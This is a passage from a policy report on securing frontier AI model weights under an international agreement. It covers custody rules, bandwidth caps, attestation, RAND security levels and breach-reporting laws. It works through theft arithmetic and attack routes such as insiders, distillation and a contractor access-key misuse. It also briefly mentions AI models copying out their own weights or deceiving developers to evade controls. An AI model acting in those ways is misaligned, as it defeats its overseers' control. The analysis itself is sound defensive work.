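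Two-person control stops a lone thief but fails if a spy service recruits both people. Anthropic's report excludes insiders who have access to the weights, or can request it, from the attackers its controls must withstand. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can match a government's. An agreement could at least require holders to name their custodians to the verification body, rotate the pairs and log each approval in a record that the custodians cannot edit.

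### Moving and deleting copies

Suppose the developer wants to run Heron-2 at a second site. The draft requires any transfer that exceeds the enclave's outbound limit to be made on encrypted physical media. A thief who steals the drive can't read the file as long as the key travelled separately. A fast link between the two enclaves would be more convenient, but anyone who controlled one end could use it to send out the whole model.

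The draft calls for encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" but gives little more detail about transport, so an agreement would have to specify the steps. Two custodians at the first site could write the encrypted copy to a drive and record its serial number. A courier would take the drive to the second site, and the key would follow by another route after that site confirmed delivery. Staff there would decrypt the file inside their enclave, compare its hash with the signed list and destroy the drive. Both sites would update the declaration the same day.

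Transfers to another company carry a further risk, because the recipient could remove the model's refusals just as a thief could. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a similar warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA about published models. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, access approval and protection against insiders. An agreement should therefore require a recipient to accept all the custody duties before the file arrives.

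American export law offers a precedent for restricting who may receive a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national, and the company disabled both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary dropped the licence requirement for exporting or transferring Mythos 5 to a list of named entities and their foreign employees, Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. The order covered access to the models, not only possession of the weights, and one government decided who was on the list. Rival states could also use a list of named recipients, but they probably would not give each other the power to approve it, since Washington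 would hardly let Beijing veto an American company's customers. A duty to notify the other parties of each new recipient within a day or two looks more attainable.

When the developer retires Heron-2, it can wipe the drives, and Anthropic's controls include procedures for destroying storage media securely. If all copies outside the enclave are encrypted, destroying the key is more thorough because it makes them all unusable at once, including any forgotten backups. The draft also suggests that chips in an enclave erase their sensitive data when they detect tampering, which would amount to an emergency deletion. For planned deletions, an agreement could require two custodians to destroy the key and the media and sign a record of it.

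### How much an outbound bandwidth cap protects

An outbound bandwidth cap is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It differs from most defences in that it still works when the attacker has beaten everything else and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the last line of defence but give no figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attacker the holder expects. The arithmetic is simple enough to do here:

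shortest time to leak = file size ÷ cap

text served per second = cap ÷ bytes per token

Stored at one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model is a file of one terabyte. A token of text takes up about four bytes.

| Cap | Shortest time to leak 1 TB | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kB/s | About 3 years | 2,500 |
| 100 kB/s | About 4 months | 25,000 |
| 1 MB/s | About 12 days | 250,000 |
| 4 MB/s | About 3 days | 1,000,000 |

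These are worst cases, in which the thief uses the whole connection to send weights and nobody notices that the normal traffic is missing. Compression shortens all these times, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues, so the parties should base the cap on the size of the smallest usable version of the file.

The lowest cap, 2,500 tokens a second, would suit a research group. It is enough for fifty researchers at once if each receives fifty tokens a second. Much of a modern model's output is intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to see, and the draft suggests removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. If nine-tenths of the output is intermediate reasoning, the model can generate 25,000 tokens a second under the same cap. The draft also suggests having the protected model write experiment plans for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. The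 task force has in mind a laboratory whose best model is valuable mainly for the research it does inside the company.

A public service that sends a million tokens a second needs 4 MB/s, or about 350 gigabytes a day, and a thief could use the same connection to take the model in three days. To stretch the theft to a year, the operator would have to lower the cap to about 32 kB/s, which is enough for less than 1% of the service's traffic. Images make the problem worse because a one-megabyte image uses as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens. The draft states that the cap relies on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, the holder needs other controls. Thiergart's 2025 talk left open whether developers could continue inference at all under the strictest security level.

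Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the conflict. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that operators could compress the answers and lower the cap to match, because ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. It also sketches a system in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker gateway model, which writes the full reply to the user. This would protect the stronger model well, but customers would be paying for text from the weaker one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes checking a server's outputs against what the model should have produced. It estimates that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, though the tests used much smaller models, of 3 to 30 billion weights.

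How long a leak needs to take depends on how long the model stays valuable. Three years is plenty in an open race, but under a halt, when a stolen model would keep its rank, a patient thief would lose little by waiting. A halt would also leave less research to do inside the laboratories, so much of the value of the existing models would lie in serving the public, which is the use that a strict cap rules out. The cap therefore fits an agreement with conditional limits better than a halt. (The revenue that developers would lose from restricted serving belongs with the other costs.)

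A drafter also has to say what the cap applies to. If the developer keeps Heron-2 in five enclaves, each capped at 10 kB/s, a thief with access to all five can take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in under eight months. So the cap should apply to the model, with all its enclaves sharing one allowance.

A cap too loose to prevent theft might still be tight enough to help enforce the limit on training. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that can flow in and out of small groups of chips (128, for example) to stop the groups from joining in a large hidden training run. Inference sends out only text, whereas training across sites has to exchange updates to all the weights. At 4 MB/s, one full exchange for a trillion-weight model would take about three days, and an ordinary run needs many thousands of exchanges. Training methods that exchange data rarely, or compress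 it heavily, would weaken this protection.

### Keys that open only on approved chips

Contracts and inspections cannot physically stop a cloud company or customer from copying a file it can read. Hardware custody is meant to prevent this by sending the weights encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to chips that prove they are running approved software. To produce this proof, called attestation, a chip measures the software it has started and signs the result with a secret key installed at the factory. The weights are then readable only inside the chip, where the building's owner is not supposed to be able to reach them.

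In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard along these lines, the Weight Custody Manifest. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, writes in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the aim is for the customer to run the machines while access to the weights depends on release conditions that anyone involved can verify. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange, which begins when the customer's system asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The system's processors return a signed attestation that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for the delivery. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates and their revocation status, and whether the evidence is fresh. It sends the decryption key only if everything matches the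 developer's conditions, and encrypts it so that only that running system can open it.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, and that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. The match is reassuring about the build process but is little evidence of security. The tests that outsiders can run show less, because all 91 public checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the graphics processor, and the public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program with a placeholder key. Passing these tests shows that the protocol's logic works as written. A developer would need a separate test on the actual machines, and Siddique himself writes that an open format needs independent implementations.

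OPAQUE acknowledges a more basic limit. If an attacker extracts the secret key from a chip, the broker cannot tell the attacker's signature from the chip's own, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind. The protection may well be enough for a business customer with a contract to honour and a reputation to lose, but a state that hosts the chips in its own building has time to take them apart. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of the threats they design for. An agreement between rivals could therefore use attestation as evidence, but it should not treat a valid signature as conclusive.

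A secure weight module, a specialised, tamper-resistant piece of hardware, would aim to protect weights better against theft and misuse, but for now it is a research goal. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Developing such a module came eighth in importance, and wider use of hardware-isolated computing came fourth. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, though the rankings came from the people they consulted. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers take years to develop new security features. An agreement could therefore set a date after which new chips for covered models must have these features, and rely on guards, cameras and caps until then.

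### Who holds the keys

Under sole custody, the developer keeps both the file and the key. This is roughly how companies work today, and it would be the easiest arrangement for every party to accept. But it doesn't protect the other parties if the developer or its government decides to misuse the model. And if the weights sit on rented servers, the cloud provider may also be able to get at them. Anthropic has committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, and the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all rent cloud servers to AI developers.

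Splitting the key among several people prevents any one of them from opening the file alone. In the standard method, the key is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the key is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x, and three people could each receive one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and find the 7, but one person can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. Using a curve instead of a line, the scheme can require three or more people to recover the key.

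The difficult choice is who receives the shares. If the developer, its government and the verification body each hold one and any two can open the file, the developer and the government can do so without the body. If the body's share is always required, the body can stop a model that hospitals or an army rely on by withholding its share, and so can any state with enough influence over the body. Few governments would accept that for a model in daily use.

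Split keys have two other weaknesses. First, the shares have to be combined on some machine before the model can run, and whoever controls that machine can keep the reassembled key, so the scheme depends on the same imperfect chips as attestation. Second, the developer had the unencrypted weights before the key was split, and splitting it does nothing about any copy the developer set aside during training. Splitting the key does protect a party from thieves and its own rogue employees, which is reason enough to require it inside each company, but it gives one party much less protection against another.

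Under third-party custody, a neutral organisation would hold the weights or run the building where they are stored. The closest proposal is Scher and Thiergart's "mutually trusted data center", a site that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak what happens inside. They intended it for re-running samples of declared work, and they call even that a tall order. Parties would find it harder still to accept the site as permanent storage for their best models, because it would have to be on some state's territory and would attract many intelligence services. Inspectors might still use such a site to test a model without taking a copy away.

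The neutral body could instead store only the encrypted file while the developer keeps the key, so a thief would have to steal from both. This would suit models that nobody needs to run, such as old checkpoints or a finished model that the agreement forbids anyone to use. The developer would give up its own copies and could reopen the model only with the body's consent. A party loses little by locking away a model it had no permission to use, but the other parties would still have to trust that it kept no copy.

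## Choosing the security standard

Custody rules reduce the number of copies of the weights, but the agreement still has to specify which attackers the remaining copies must be protected against. Defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and the stronger ones take years to build. RAND's five-level scale is the natural starting point for a drafter, because later standards and the debate over today's companies' security both use it.

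### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also has every measure from SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
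|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a commercial cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorists, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
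| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly. Neither protects against employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to an SL2 system. At SL3 the company starts to defend itself against its own staff by cutting the number of people who can reach the weights. It also pays an elite outside team, with access to the designs and code, to attack its systems, and it uses two independent layers of security so that a thief who gets past the first still has to get past the second.

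At SL4, the company stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware for its most important protections, periodically tests employees' integrity, and vets its investors. The number of layers of security doubles because intelligence agencies have large stocks of zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states prioritize. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

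These definitions are too loose to use as treaty obligations. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading agencies, and RAND claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most of their top-priority ones. Neither a theft nor a year without one would prove whether a holder had met its required level. If the agreement only required holders to "be at SL4", lawyers could dispute indefinitely whether a holder had complied.

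### How experts rated 38 ways to steal a model

To decide which measures belonged at each level, RAND listed 38 attack routes, from password guessing and bribery to an armed break-in and a military takeover. The experts helped score each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score represents the rough chance that a single operation would succeed by that route against an average technology company with SL1 defences. For example, RAND (2024) put the chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software at less than 20% for an amateur and more than 80% for the most capable state.

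RAND placed the defences against each attack route at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. On eight routes, criminals and less capable attackers scored 1 but states scored higher, so defences against those routes appear only at SL4 and SL5. Spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed technician or a forgotten copy on a weaker server.

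The scores are informed guesses, which RAND describes as the centre of mass of expert opinion. The experts disagreed most about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also suspects that it understated the threat, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores date from 2024, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and a mediocre hacker with similar agents may now belong a level higher.

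Each score also describes only one attempt. If an operation has a 10% chance of success and the attacker tries ten times independently, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The risk of failure also compounds over time. A defence with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten years. That might be acceptable in an open race, where newer models would overtake a stolen one. Under a halt, the stolen model would keep its rank, so the parties would need a stronger standard than the same model needs today.

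### What has replaced the 2024 measures

RAND offered its 2024 measures as a starting point for companies to adapt. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) sets out a standard list of 262 security controls for SL3, to defend against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

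For SL4, a drafter can start with the 2024 measures. Some are easy to turn into obligations, such as meeting the US government's "High" security baseline for cloud services and regularly trying, by both automated and manual means, to smuggle out the company's own weights. Others would reopen disagreements among RAND's experts. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

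The SL5 draft describes the attacker in the most detail. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. The task force wants AI laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to.

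Besides the limits of private vetting, the draft leaves some large questions open. It requires companies to quarantine and screen outside data, since an attacker may have planted material that corrupts a model during training, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. They also don't know whether long-distance links between sites can be made safe, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. And although they treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, this version has no measures aimed specifically at it, so drafters who fear losing control of AI would have to write their own.

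RAND has also revised its view that SL5 is out of reach, at least for running finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 data centers that use data diodes, which are hardware links that let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND believes companies or governments could build them today with proven technology. Because these data centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

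These buildings would suit a halt better than an open race. After a halt there are no large training runs to accommodate, and fixed software is less of a problem when the model isn't changing. A ministry or a research institute could use a halted model this way, but the buildings could not serve a chatbot with millions of users. The proposal is still only a design. Researchers behind the RAND scale write in an essay for the Institute for Progress that no existing facility can both defend frontier systems against the most capable states and make full use of them.

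### Two leading developers at about level three

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

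Anthropic's own statements make its rating believable. In an August risk report, it acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, and it maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used multiple layers of protection, according to the Greek outlet Proto Thema, but a company at almost any security level could say the same. The Israeli news site ynet notes that the newspaper's report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. Ynet adds that Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

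If the ratings are right, two of the world's leading developers would immediately be in breach of an agreement that required SL3 from the day it took effect.

### Fixed controls or tested results

A drafter can list what holders must do or describe what their defences must achieve. A RAND catalogue has a typical example of the first kind of requirement: "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." An inspector can check such a requirement quickly, and two inspectors from rival countries would probably agree on whether it was met.

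A checklist of controls is also easy to satisfy without becoming secure. Suppose the developer of Heron-2 encrypts its weights, keeps the key on the same server, and authorises 900 employees to have access. It has complied with the wording, but a thief who gets into the server gets both the weights and the key. Better wording would fix this example, but a list of 262 controls leaves many similar gaps, and a company that wants to pass cheaply will look for them. RAND warned that overly prescriptive rules can distract an organisation from its actual security needs, and it did not intend its 2024 measures as a compliance regime. It also warned that an organisation can follow flexible guidance faithfully and still be insecure.

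Testing results means hiring people to try to steal the weights. The IFP essay proposes quarterly attacks on important American AI systems, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials, and the companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Such a test would soon expose the key on the server.

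But a failed attack proves little, because a team with a 50% chance of success each time would still fail all four quarterly tests in about one year in sixteen. Choosing the team is harder still. The IFP essay argues that commercial testers cannot replicate the techniques of state agencies. Yet China would never let the NSA attack its laboratories as a test, and the United States would refuse the Chinese equivalent. Each government would therefore have to test its own companies and report the results to a rival, and it would be tempted to send a team that would go easy on them.

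Fixed controls and tests fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both. Fixed controls could be the legal minimum, because the parties can agree on whether a holder has them. Testers would then look for weaknesses that the controls don't cover. A holder that failed a test would violate the agreement only if it didn't fix the weakness within a set number of days. If failing were itself a violation, holders would have a reason to want easy tests.

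### Which models need which level, and by when

Requiring the same security level for every covered model would be simple, but any level would be wrong for many of them. SL3 is too weak for a model that could help build a biological weapon, while SL5 would be far too strict for one that barely passes the training threshold and is about as capable as a model that has already been published.

Companies have tried tying security to capability. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed a capability threshold. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of such policies, explained that the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal assessments,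 according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He also thought the goals were too ambitious, and wrote that he runs a faster five kilometres when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for the world record.

An agreement would recreate this pressure, because a lower score would spare a developer from having to construct an expensive building. The agreement could reduce the pressure by having someone other than the developer assign the security level, using the same capability tests that decide whether the model is covered. The level should apply to every copy of the model, because a thief needs only one. Guarding Heron-2 at SL5 in the developer's building achieves little if a cloud company keeps another copy at SL2.

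If deadlines are immediate, nobody can meet the higher levels, and the parties will either ignore the duty or quietly reinterpret "SL5" as whatever they already have. Distant deadlines let developers postpone the work until it is too late to finish, since the buildings and hardware the SL5 draft calls for take years to prepare. RAND advises companies that must climb several levels quickly to start on the slow measures of the higher levels while still finishing the lower ones.

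The agreement could therefore set deadlines for starting as well as finishing. Developers might have three months to gather their copies into a few monitored systems and a year to reach SL3, which matches RAND's estimate. For the most dangerous models, they would also have to choose an SL5 site and order the hardware with long delivery times in that first year, then finish the work by a fixed date around 2030. A missed purchase order would be visible years before a missed completion date, so the other parties could complain while there was still time to act.

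### Who revises the standard

Any list of controls goes out of date. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA said on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The custody rules rely on encryption for drives, backups and attestation. If an encryption method became unsafe, holders would have to replace it within weeks, but amending a treaty takes years.

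Letting the companies revise the standard would be fast, but they could also weaken it whenever it became inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than three years after version 1.0. Frequent revision is fine in a voluntary policy, but the other parties to an agreement need to know that a commitment they made concessions to get will still apply next year.

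Leaving the standard to an American agency would be no better for China, which could hardly accept a standard that its rival could rewrite. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 draft are both based on NIST's catalogue, and the draft takes its building rules from American intelligence agencies. The negotiators could describe the function of each control in neutral terms, such as "no single person can decrypt the weights", and let each party implement the control under its own national standard.

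A technical body with experts from both sides could then keep the list current. The MIRI draft's emergency procedure for changing its training threshold could work here too. It would need a confidential channel, because attackers who saw an urgent instruction to replace a particular device would learn which device to target. Even then, the other great power's representatives would see the instruction.

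### When the other signatory is the strongest attacker

In an agreement between the United States and China, each party is the other's most capable attacker. SL3 is designed to stop criminals and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, but stealing the other party's best model would be a high-priority operation. Only SL5 addresses operations of that kind, so any lower standard leaves the weights vulnerable to theft by the other party.

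A lower standard would still be worth having, because both governments want to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and smaller states, and a criminal who steals a model can sell it to anyone. Reaching SL4 would also make theft harder for the other signatory. RAND defines SL4 attackers as states that can run such operations more than 100 times a year, whereas even the most capable states mount only a handful of top-priority ones. A state facing SL4 defences would have to use one of those top-priority operations for each attempt. This protection is limited, because under a halt a single successful theft might be enough.

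Negotiators may also want SL5 less than they say in public. Each government would like the other's weights to be secure against everyone but itself. If China's laboratories reached SL5, American intelligence would lose a way to steal their models and to find out whether China was complying. Chinese intelligence would lose the same if American laboratories reached SL5. Both sides might therefore settle for SL3 or SL4, each believing that it is better than the other at stealing weights.

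Even if both sides wanted SL5, they could not easily help each other reach it. According to The Free Press Journal, Rosen argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialised expertise. The NSA could provide these to OpenAI but would not provide them to a Chinese laboratory, because explaining how to block an attack reveals that the attack exists. Each side would have to build its defences with secret help from its own agencies, and the other side would struggle to judge how good those defences were.

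RAND also mostly assumes a foreign attacker, but warns that weights will be much harder for laboratories to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A government can often get the weights without breaking in, by ordering the company to hand them over. No security level prevents that, so the agreement has to address it through the duty to declare, which should also cover copies held by ministries.

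In the years before SL5 is ready, the best protection is to keep fewer models where attackers can reach them. Parties could encrypt any top model that nobody needs to run, store it offline and destroy the other copies. An intelligence agency might still steal it, but would need people inside the building instead of a connection from abroad. Models in daily use would remain exposed, and the agreement would depend on each side choosing not to steal the other's, perhaps because it had promised not to or feared getting caught. Requiring SL5 from the first day would not remove that dependence, because nobody could comply.

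### What others can take without the weights

Even perfect protection for the weight file would not protect the knowledge of how to make it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies RAND's approach to the techniques that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 attack routes and proposes five separate security levels for such insights. Insights are hard to secure because the same one may be in source code, an old message and the memories of six researchers, and some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. An outbound bandwidth cap cannot contain insights that small, because even at the lowest cap in the earlier table, 10 kilobytes per second, a page of text leaves the enclave in about a third of a second.

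Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. At the higher levels, researchers would work in isolated facilities with restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Many would find these conditions harder to accept than any rule about files, because they change jobs often and are used to talking about their work.

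How much this matters depends on the agreement. Under a strict halt, a thief who learns a better training method still needs a training run to use it, but the method makes a small run more productive. In the earlier illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved every eight months. If a thief obtained three years of such progress, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what used to take more than 2 × 10²⁵. Even if no weights were stolen, the limit on training would then permit much more capable models than the negotiators intended.

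A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. RAND included distillation among the 38 routes in 2024, though the experts were very unsure how well the AI-specific routes would work. In September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the competitor needs to extract far less data to make it. A billion tokens of answers come to about four gigabytes, which would pass through the 10-kilobyte-per-second cap in under five days, compared with three years for a one-terabyte file. Limits on each account help only a little, because a competitor can open many accounts. The only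 complete defence is not to sell access, so the parties would have to decide whether to restrict who may buy access to the most capable models.

Someone who only wants to misuse a model may not need a copy of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, Mythos Preview was available to them without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took any weights, and a holder could meet every control on a list for weights and still have this happen. An agreement that aims to prevent misuse would therefore need a separate standard for access keys and the contractors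 who hold them.

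## Writing the duty to report a breach

Some thefts will succeed whatever security level the parties choose. A prompt report would let the other parties search their computing clusters for the stolen model, fix the same flaw in their laboratories and prepare for the misuse the model makes easier. The victim is usually the only party that can send this report, and it has good reasons to withhold it.

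### Suspicion, access or copying

A breach usually comes to light in stages. Suppose that on a Monday, a log at Heron-2's main site shows that a custodian's account read the weights while the custodian was on holiday. By Thursday, the security team has confirmed that an intruder was using the account. Three weeks later, police find a drive containing the weights in an employee's flat. The duty to report could begin at suspicion, confirmed access or confirmed copying.

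Confirmed copying is the most certain trigger for a report but the least useful, because a competent intruder deletes the logs and the holder may never find proof. Under this trigger, a holder could know that a foreign agency had full access to its weights for a week and still have no duty to report it.

A duty triggered by suspicion has the opposite fault, because security teams look into odd log entries every day. If a laboratory investigates 300 alerts a year and one is real, it must report 299 false alarms. The recipients would soon stop reading the reports, each of which would reveal something about the laboratory's defences.

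A workable middle ground is to start the duty when the holder reasonably believes that someone has gained unauthorised access, whether or not any copying is proven. In the example, the duty would begin by Thursday at the latest. Holders could still argue about what is reasonable, so the clause could add a few triggers from the custody rules that need no judgment: a drive that fails to arrive, a decryption without a second approver, a count of copies that doesn't match the declaration, or a file outside the declared sites whose hash matches a declared one. If the drive was only misplaced, the holder withdraws the report and pays nothing.

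### Four existing duties, and whether theft alone is enough

Four legal texts already deal with reporting stolen weights. One is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted its security chapter, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The other three are American state laws that apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces California's SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's definitions and penalties, and New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) contains the deadlines. The Illinois details below come from Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures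 Act*, a version of SB 315 that predates the governor's signature.

| Text | Trigger for weights | Is theft alone enough? | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, that the model's involvement led to or is reasonably suspected of causing | Probably, but open to dispute | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
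| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | No | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
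| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | No | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

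If a spy service stole Heron-2 and used it quietly, the weight-theft trigger in these states would not apply, because nobody would have died or been hurt. If someone were hurt a year later, the developer would have to learn of the injury and connect it to the theft before it had an incident to report. By then, a report would do little to help anyone find the copy.

California may have added the harm condition as a late concession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislature's session ended, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually cause harm, though the analysis does not name the categories. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York and Illinois then adopted the narrow definition. Davis Wright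 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

A developer might have to report a model that smuggles out its own weights, even where it would not have to report a person who stole them. The three laws also count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This trigger requires no injury, and a drafter could extend it to people.

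The EU code comes closest to covering theft by itself, because it lists the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" by name. Its wording is open to argument in two places. First, the model's own involvement must have led to the breach, directly or indirectly. A model that copies itself plainly meets this condition, but if a technician walked out with the weights on a drive, the company could argue that its model was only the thing stolen. Second, the AI Act's definitions take priority over the code's wording, and Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disrupted infrastructure, or serious harm to property. The code is also to be interpreted by its purpose, which favours reporting. Still, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, another law firm's commentary, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the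 code leaves unanswered.

All four duties fall on developers, so a cloud company or customer that loses its copy doesn't have to report the loss, and the developer can report only what it finds out. In the three states, developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report, but only those with revenue above that face civil penalties for failing to do so. An agreement could close both gaps by placing the duty on every holder. It could close the harm gap by stating that unauthorised access to covered weights is reportable whether or not anyone has been harmed.

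### When the clock starts

The event that starts the reporting period matters more than the number of days allowed. In New York, the period can start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could delay that determination by keeping its investigation open, so the law also starts the period when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. California counts from discovery but does not specify how sure the developer must be.

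*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, calls provisions such as the 72-hour limit a marked departure from California's law. The difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters a great deal for weights because, by the earlier arithmetic, a thief with a hundred chips could train the refusals out of a stolen model in little more than a day. A report on day 15 might still help other laboratories fix the flaw, but it would come too late to catch the model before someone had altered and copied it.

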